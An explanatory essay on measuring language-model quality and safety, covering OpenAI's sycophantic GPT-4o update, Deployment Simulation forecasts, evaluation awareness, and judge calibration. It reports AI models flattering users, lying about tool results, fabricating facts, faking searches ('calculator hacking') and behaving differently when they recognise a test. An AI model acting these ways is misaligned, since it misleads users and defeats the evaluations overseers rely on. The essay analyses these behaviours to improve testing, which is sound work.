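OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025, and they soon complained that it flattered them. The model had become sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them even when honest criticism would have helped more. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), it told one user, who was joking, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

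Before the release, OpenAI staff had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then ran A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users liked it.

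### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, so a model could become much more sycophantic without scoring lower. This gap is surprising, because OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy and a competitor, Anthropic, had built a test for it in 2022.

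The A/B tests did expose users to the flattery, but they tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training rewards, so it trained the model partly on user approval and then tested it by measuring user approval. OpenAI believes that adding these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The first of the three links that Meta's proxy depends on had failed, because the measured outcome did not represent the one that mattered.

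An A/B test also can't detect a fault that both versions share. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count as sycophantic too.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a narrower reason: the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer A/B test might have revealed the problem if people tire of flattery, but if they don't, approval is a flawed target over any period. People do like flattery at first. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, in hypothetical situations and in live conversations.

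Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, directly compared benchmark results with user ratings. They used standing instructions to turn GPT-5.4 mini into an "objective" assistant and two sycophantic ones, and also tested a baseline without special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But in two studies with about 200 people each, one on policy debates and one on writing emails, participants rated the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

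The most sycophantic assistant did not score significantly higher than the baseline. The debates were about matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, where a more accurate assistant has little chance to show its advantage. Each debate lasted at most seven exchanges, so the study can't show whether people tire of flattery. Still, a company that chose among these assistants by satisfaction would reject the one that best resisted pressure.

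The expert testers were right about HH, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable their impressions are. It would help to know how often they had the same feeling about updates that turned out well.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, but developers can write such a test only for a fault they have already thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only when a model meets the full range of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's attempt to bring that range into testing before release. The method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

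1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
4. Have an AI grader check the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
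5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

In a pre-release test, GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2. The grader for hateful content flagged 25.1 replies per 100,000. After GPT-5.4's release, the grader flagged 39.0 per 100,000 in real use. The test underestimated the rate but correctly predicted a rise from GPT-5.2's 17.9.

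No person rates the new replies, so this is a form of annotator-free benchmark that uses real conversations instead of the usual test questions. It forecasts only misbehaviour, which is one part of deployed quality, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) suggests that it could forecast any property of a model in use.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as "lying about tools", where a model invents or misreports the results of a search. The sample leaves out business accounts, conversations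 with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the method and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

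### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already had a test built from difficult prompts, which are real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods can predict whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common with the next model. They can be compared on nine kinds of harmful content in three successive releases, or 27 predictions each:

| Predictions | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
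|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Real rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Williams and colleagues emphasise that one method got 12 of 13 predictions right, while the other got 7. This result is impressive, but only four of the 13 predictions come from the GPT-5.4 forecast, and the two methods did equally well across all nine categories for GPT-5.4.

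Extremism accounts for three of the difficult prompts' six errors on large changes. The prompts drew no extremist content from any of the four models, so the test predicted no change each time, which counts as an error. If extremism is excluded, the simulation is right on 9 of 10 large changes and the difficult prompts on 7. Counting the three as errors is still reasonable, because extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 replies per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, and a test that every model passes can't predict such an increase.

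For small changes, neither method did much better than chance, perhaps partly because the rates are unsteady. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. The engineer with twenty similar versions would mostly face small differences, and for those this study gives little reason to prefer the simulation.

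### Predicting the rate itself

The forecast rates were usually fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

That correlation is less informative than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 replies per 100,000 and produced extremist content in fewer than five. Any forecast that gets this broad order right will correlate well with the actual rates. The simulation's forecast has a correlation of about 0.88 with GPT-5.4's published rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

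Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison as their main test. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the real counts, and found no overall advantage for the simulation over assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). If the simulation were no better than that assumption, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about two times in three.

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were excellent and some were badly wrong:

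| Misbehaviour (flagged replies per 100,000) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools, which no forecast based on old rates could have done. But it also predicted that the model would fabricate facts half as often as GPT-5.2, when it actually did so more often. It also missed the rise in encouraging emotional dependence, which is probably the category closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

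The simulation beat the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way makes the simulation look more useful than it is, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed, and a developer doesn't know before release which ones those will be.

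The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. To find out why the forecast was wrong, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The users' messages are the same, so any gap between the new replies and the real ones must come from the simulation. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation, and without the simulation's effect the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, even though they can't control what users ask.

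Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step 3. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit, run in retrospect, would have found it before the release. OpenAI knows of no other new misbehaviour in this period, so the audit has succeeded on only one fault, which was fairly common.

Williams and colleagues report that they corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, one that had made the difficult prompts look worse and another that had made the no-change forecast look worse. The advantage over difficult prompts in predicting rates shrank from eight of nine categories to six, and they advise against treating it as confirmed.

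### Errors on both sides of the comparison

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't show that either is right. If a model lies about tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches half of these, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both be about 100 per 100,000, half the true rate.

False alarms matter even more at such low rates. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 produces 10 false flags per 100,000 replies. The measured rate of violent content for GPT-5.4 was 13.7 per 100,000, so false alarms could account for most of it even with a grader whose error rate would be excellent in most uses. These false alarms would appear in both the forecast and the outcome, making the two agree more closely.

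OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier safety reports, but the forecasting study doesn't compare them with human judgment. A developer who wants actual rates would need people to check a sample of the conversations, including some that the grader passed. Several of the graders use the model's private reasoning to decide whether it meant to deceive, so their accuracy could fall if later models reveal less in that reasoning.

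### Models that recognise a test

Conventional benchmarks have another problem that better grading can't solve. A model that can detect when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than usual during a test, or worse because it treats the task as having no real consequences. The results may then not reflect how the model behaves for users.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this changed how often it misbehaved. The share of alignment tests in which it reasoned this way rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of training that included no such tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment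 because the model so often mentioned being tested.

Williams and colleagues checked whether their simulation avoids the problem. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and a separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each one came from a test or from real use. They also counted how often the first copy's reasoning mentioned an alignment test:

| Transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
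|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% |

The detector also classified 98.9% and 99.5% of two other sets of conventional tests as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

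A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also stresses. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, so its AIME score may fairly measure its mathematical ability unless it underperforms on purpose. Awareness is a more serious problem for tests of honesty or safety, where the model only has to choose the good behaviour. It probably affects results on OpenAI's difficult prompts less than results on the tests in the table, because those prompts come from real conversations.

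Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or real use. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

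The same study found a possible weakness in simulations that reuse old conversations. The models' judgments depended partly on which model had written the replies in a transcript, and the effect remained after a different model rewrote up to the last nine messages. A new model that continues an older model's conversation could detect the mismatch. In OpenAI's comparison of real and simulated use, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, so the comparison could not reveal this problem.

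OpenAI found more evaluation awareness when it used the method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so Astra may have behaved better partly because it noticed the test more often. Among tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, about the same reduction as across all tasks. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains Astra's better behaviour, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

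Coding tasks are harder to simulate than chat because the model runs commands and reads files. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another language model makes up the results of its commands. In the earlier study, a judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair, and an error rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Giving the simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time and other records raised the judge's error rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. For Astra, the error rate was 42.6%.

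### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat any of this with OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared how often those replies were flagged with the rates in real use.

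One study tested unusually directly whether a benchmark ranks released models correctly. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, it ranked five models by their rate on WildChat and by their rate in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which means that roughly seven of the ten pairs of models were in the right order. WildChat is therefore informative, but an auditor who used it to decide which of two models misbehaves more would often be wrong.

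Forecasts of the rates were also less accurate than those from recent private data. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. An error of 2.44 is surprisingly small given that the conversations were two to three years old and many were very short. Outsiders usually can't see the models' private reasoning, but hiding it from the graders increased the errors only slightly on average, though the increase was much larger for concealed uncertainty.

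WildChat was least accurate for misbehaviour that mostly arises when a model uses tools or works on long tasks. By one measure, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the rest. An auditor could reasonably use WildChat to study an ordinary chatbot but shouldn't rely on it for a coding agent.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appear in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated safety audits, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This correlation doesn't validate either ranking, since both come from automated tests and there were no real-use rates for the other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect general model quality.

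### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even a realistic simulation can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and by the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be three times as high if 200,000 replies contained no failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. But if each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 had one conversation a week, the same failure would happen about 50 times a week.

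Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. This could make rare failures easier to find, but only if old conversations contain the kind of request that triggers them. When a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, few old conversations will include requests for it.

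## How developers use benchmarks without annotators

A test may help a team decide what to work on next even if it can't rule out a one-in-ten-million failure. Liu and colleagues recommend AlignEval for this kind of use by benign evaluators, such as developers who need to test one version after another.

There is a good case for trusting a developer with an imperfect benchmark when they want to know which version of their model is better. They have no reason to game the test, since a false score would only mislead them. They can also repeat the test every day at little cost. If they choose the wrong version during development, they can usually return to an earlier one before any user sees the mistake.

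Choosing models by benchmark score selects for the benchmark's errors, even if the developer doesn't intend it. A team that always keeps the highest-scoring version keeps whatever raised its score, including luck and any traits that the judge rewards but users don't like. If the benchmark makes the same errors each time, rerunning it will probably favour the same version again, so the team needs other evidence to discover and correct a wrong choice.

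### What 100 runs cost

Judge fees are small for one run, but a team may test hundreds of versions. People cost much more. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers $242 per model to compare its answers with a reference model's on 805 instructions. The other fees below are Liu and colleagues' estimates from 2025:

| Method | Fee per run | Fee for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
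| Crowdworkers (Dubois and colleagues) | $242 | $24,200 |
| Arena-Hard | $20 | $2,000 |
| AlpacaEval | $10 | $1,000 |
| GPT-4o as a plain judge on Arena-Hard's prompts | $2 | $200 |
| MixEval (hard version) | $0.10 | $10 |
| AlignEval or IFEval | $0 | $0 |

These fees leave out the cost of running the model under test. On AlignEval, the model must read 2,671 instructions with two answers each. If an instruction and its answers average 1,500 tokens, a run takes about 4 million tokens, and 100 runs take 400 million. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, but the model must write a full answer to each, and writing a token usually costs more than reading one.

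$2,000 is a small sum for a company that trains its own models, so fees alone are a weak reason to prefer AlignEval to Arena-Hard. They matter more to a university group or a team that wants to score every checkpoint of every training run.

### Simulated feedback in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could compare training methods without paying for human preferences each time. It replaces crowdworkers with 13 simulated annotators, which are language models with different prompts. When AlpacaFarm produces training data, it reverses a quarter of the labels at random, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

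To test the simulator, Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated models with simulated preferences, then did the same with human preferences. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Some comparisons were easy, such as GPT-4 against a LLaMA 7B model with no instruction training, but the correlation was still 0.94 among the six models they had fine-tuned from LLaMA 7B, with only one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. That is encouraging for the engineer with twenty versions, which also share a base model. However, the engineer's versions are probably much closer together than these six, which differed in their whole training method or in the amount of data and had win rates with human raters ranging from 37.9% to 55.1%.

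Simulated feedback was much worse than human feedback for training the final model. With human preferences, the best training method, a form of reinforcement learning called PPO, produced a model that human raters preferred to the reference model 55% of the time. With AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences, raters preferred the PPO model only 43% of the time, no better than the 44% for the model it started from. A team could have used the simulator to find out that PPO was the best method, but would still have needed human data to get a better model from it.

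A simulator that works well for training a model can be a worse guide to choosing a method. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, without the deliberate noise, trained a better model (50%). They also made picking the best of 1,024 answers look much better than PPO, but human raters disagreed.

### The best of twenty equal versions

Even a perfect judge can mislead a team that tests many versions, because some versions get lucky with the prompts. Suppose that all twenty of the engineer's versions would truly beat the baseline on 50% of prompts, and that the engineer tests each one on 500. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured win rate and the true one) is

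√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

For AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions, the same formula gives 1.8 points, which agrees with the errors Dubois and colleagues report for win rates near 50%.

The highest of twenty independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the top version will appear about 4.2 points better than it is. The figure would be 2.6 points with five versions and 5.6 with a hundred.

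A fresh test set corrects this. The engineer runs the winner again on 500 prompts that weren't used to choose it. Its luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so its win rate returns to 50% on average. The new figure still has a standard error of 2.2 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This works only if the engineer doesn't also use the second set to choose a version. If the engineer tests the top five versions on it and reports the best score, that score will again be about 2.6 points too high.

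Picking the top scorer is still worthwhile when the versions really do differ. If their true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer will appear about 4.6 points better than the average version but will really be about 0.8 points better. The engineer would therefore badly overstate the gain by reporting the first score.

The 4.2-point figure assumes that the versions' errors are independent. In practice, a benchmark gives every version the same prompts, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together and leaves the order alone. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of r, the lead due to chance shrinks to

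4.2 × √(1 − r) points.

With r = 0.5, it is about 3 points.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured how much it helps to test two systems on the same texts, using six sets of human-rated machine translations. Using different texts for each system would have raised the variance of the measured difference between them by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. Those figures would put the engineer's chance lead between about 2.5 and 3.9 points. The lead could be smaller still, because versions of one model may succeed and fail on the same prompts more often than rival translation systems do.

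Shared prompts can still make all twenty versions look too good or too bad. The engineer should therefore also run the current model on the fresh prompts and compare the winner's new score with the current model's new score, not an old one.

Fresh prompts can't correct a judge's bias, though. If the judge scores flattering answers higher and the team builds each week's versions from the last winner, part of the rise in score will come from flattery. Scores will rise just as much on new prompts, because the judge still has the same bias.

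### Screening, regression tests and releases

These errors matter less when a team uses a benchmark to choose which versions to test further, because a weak version that gets through wastes only a test slot. Suppose one version is truly 3 points better than nineteen equal rivals, with independent errors as before. It will get the top score only about 33% of the time, but it will be in the top five about 73% of the time. A team that sends the top five versions to human raters or an A/B test is therefore much less likely to miss the best one than a team that simply picks the top scorer. Meta uses its engagement proxy this way, to decide which versions to test first.

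When screening rejects the best version, nobody finds out. A team can estimate how much quality it loses this way by occasionally sending a randomly chosen rejected version to the next stage.

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change. In a test of five prompt designs on two small open models, adding general rules to the user's prompt sometimes made results much worse. On 30 questions that required answering from supplied documents and citing them properly, Qwen 2.5 7B passed 26 before the rules were added and 9 after. Stricter instructions about output format, however, helped both models extract data. A team therefore needs a separate test for each task its product performs.

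Small test sets can detect a collapse like this one but not a slow decline. At a pass rate of 87%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 17 points with 30 independent cases and 7 points with 200, or somewhat less when both versions get the same cases. Five successive changes could each lower the pass rate by 2 points without being detected. The decline is easier to see when developers compare each new version with one from several months ago as well as with yesterday's.

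The chance to correct a wrong choice later is a strong reason to rely on a benchmark in screening but a weak one at release, when a mistake reaches every user. A company can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update, but it can't undo the advice that people have already followed.

### Calibrating a judge on a small sample

A team that can get a few hundred trusted ratings can use them to correct the judge. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose these steps:

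1. A cheap judge scores every version's answers to the same prompts.
2. Trusted raters score a small share of the current version's answers, usually 5% to 25%.
3. A computer fits a curve to the answers that have both scores. It predicts the trusted rating from the judge's score and the answer's length.
4. The curve turns a new version's judge scores into predicted ratings, whose average is the estimate of its quality.
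5. Trusted raters score 50 to 200 of the new version's answers. If their ratings clearly differ from the predictions on average, the curve doesn't fit this version. The team then fits a new curve or declines to report a score.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They compared Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different standing instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version that gave deliberately poor answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, stood in for the trusted raters. With GPT-5 labelling 5% of the items, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 rate everything.

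That was the best case; across all the sample sizes and shares of labels tested, the calibrated scores ordered an average of 94.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 90.9% for the raw judge scores. Five versions form only ten pairs, four of which include the deliberately poor version that any reasonable judge should rank last. If both methods got those four right, the raw scores ordered about 85% of the other six correctly and the calibrated scores about 91%.

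Calibration helped far more with absolute scores than with rankings. In 50 repetitions, none of the 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores contained the true value. With the recommended correction, which also accounts for uncertainty in the calibration curve, about 95% did.

The main experiment used no human ratings, so it shows only that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one. If GPT-5 shares a bias with the cheap judge, the curve will preserve that bias. A team that wants to predict human opinion needs human ratings in steps 2 and 5.

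The check in step 5 flagged the poor version, which the curve had overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three new versions passed. In a separate coding test, the check also caught GPT-4o mini overrating its own programs by 0.065. An engineer's versions may differ by less than that. If single ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.2, the average of 200 ratings has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03, so the check could miss a bias large enough to reverse the order of two close versions. Checking all twenty versions would take 1,000 to 4,000 ratings, so the engineer would probably check only the finalists.

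A version can pass the check and still get misleading scores for some groups of users, because the check covers only the average, where opposite errors can cancel out. The curve may also go out of date as users' requests change. The calibration sample also has to resemble the test sample. In an experiment with pairs of answers, the first answer won 51% of the test pairs. When it won only 30% of the calibration pairs, the estimate was off by 0.14. A simpler correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed within 0.007 on average, but it was much less precise when the two samples matched.

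### Prediction-powered inference

Landesberg and Narayan save money by using one curve for several versions, but this is risky if the judge treats those versions differently. Prediction-powered inference avoids this risk by using trusted labels for every comparison. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the general method, which measures the predictions' errors on a small trusted sample and adjusts the overall estimate for them.

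Gao, Sicilia and Shi adapted it to comparisons between two systems. The judge scores both systems on many prompts, and people rate both on a few. With J for the system's average lead according to the judge on the unrated prompts, H for its lead according to people on the rated ones, and j for its lead according to the judge on those same rated prompts,

corrected lead = λJ + (H − λj),

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets.

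Suppose the judge puts a new version 6 points ahead on 5,000 unrated prompts. On 200 rated prompts, the judge puts it 5 points ahead, but people put it only 2 ahead. With λ = 1, the corrected lead is 6 + (2 − 5) = 3 points. If the rated prompts are a random sample, the judge's bias affects J and j equally and cancels out on average. With λ = 0, the judge's scores have no effect. Landesberg and Narayan's recommended correction has the same structure but uses the curve's predictions instead of raw scores.

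In the translation data, an LLM-based metric on its own gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. Gao, Sicilia and Shi warn that the standard test can produce too many false positives when there are few ratings, and offer a more conservative test for such cases.

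The judge may save fewer human ratings than a developer hopes. When prompts without human ratings far outnumber those with them, the share of ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation across prompts between people's and the judge's scores for how far one model leads another. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the ratings, and 0.3 saves 9%. A judge that ranks models well can still have a low r, because a ranking averages over many prompts, which cancels out much of the disagreement on single prompts.

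With 200 human verdicts, the engineer's estimate of a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Adding a judge with r = 0.5 would narrow that to 6. This is enough to show that a judge's 15-point lead is false, but not to choose between two good versions 2 points apart. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many trusted labels a study needs. According to the paper, researchers who count predictions as trusted labels will collect too few.

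### Offline tests and live experiments at Cursor

A company with a live product can repeatedly compare its benchmark with users' behaviour. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, does this. Its offline benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' work. Software traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives each task a real prompt and a known solution. The prompts are short and often vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one consisting of an error report and the word "fix". Cursor updates the tasks every few months as developers change how they use agents, and takes many of them from private code that is less likely to be in models' training data.

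Cursor also runs controlled experiments on live traffic, looking for consistent movement across several measures instead of trying to improve a single one. In one experiment, the company removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and learned that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. According to Jain, live tests also catch changes that the offline grader marks as correct but that feel worse to developers.

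Jain reports that CursorBench's rankings match these live measures better than public benchmarks do, which is plausible because the tasks come from the product. But this is the company's own account, and Jain doesn't name the live measures or give outsiders enough data to check the claim. Cursor's engineers may also use the tool differently from its customers.

The company's staff check whether high scores are genuine. When Claude Fable 5 set a record of 72.9% on CursorBench, they suspected it might be cheating and read its reasoning on the hardest tasks. They concluded that the model had really solved problems that earlier models couldn't.

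An engineer at Cursor who uses CursorBench to find faults in the product is a benign evaluator, but the company has a commercial reason to want a particular result when it publishes scores for its own models next to its competitors'. VentureBeat lists a CursorBench score of 61.3 for one of Cursor's models, Composer 2. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it and presented the new model Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two could build together. Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because its product supports every major model, but the description comes from a promotional article about Anthropic's own model.
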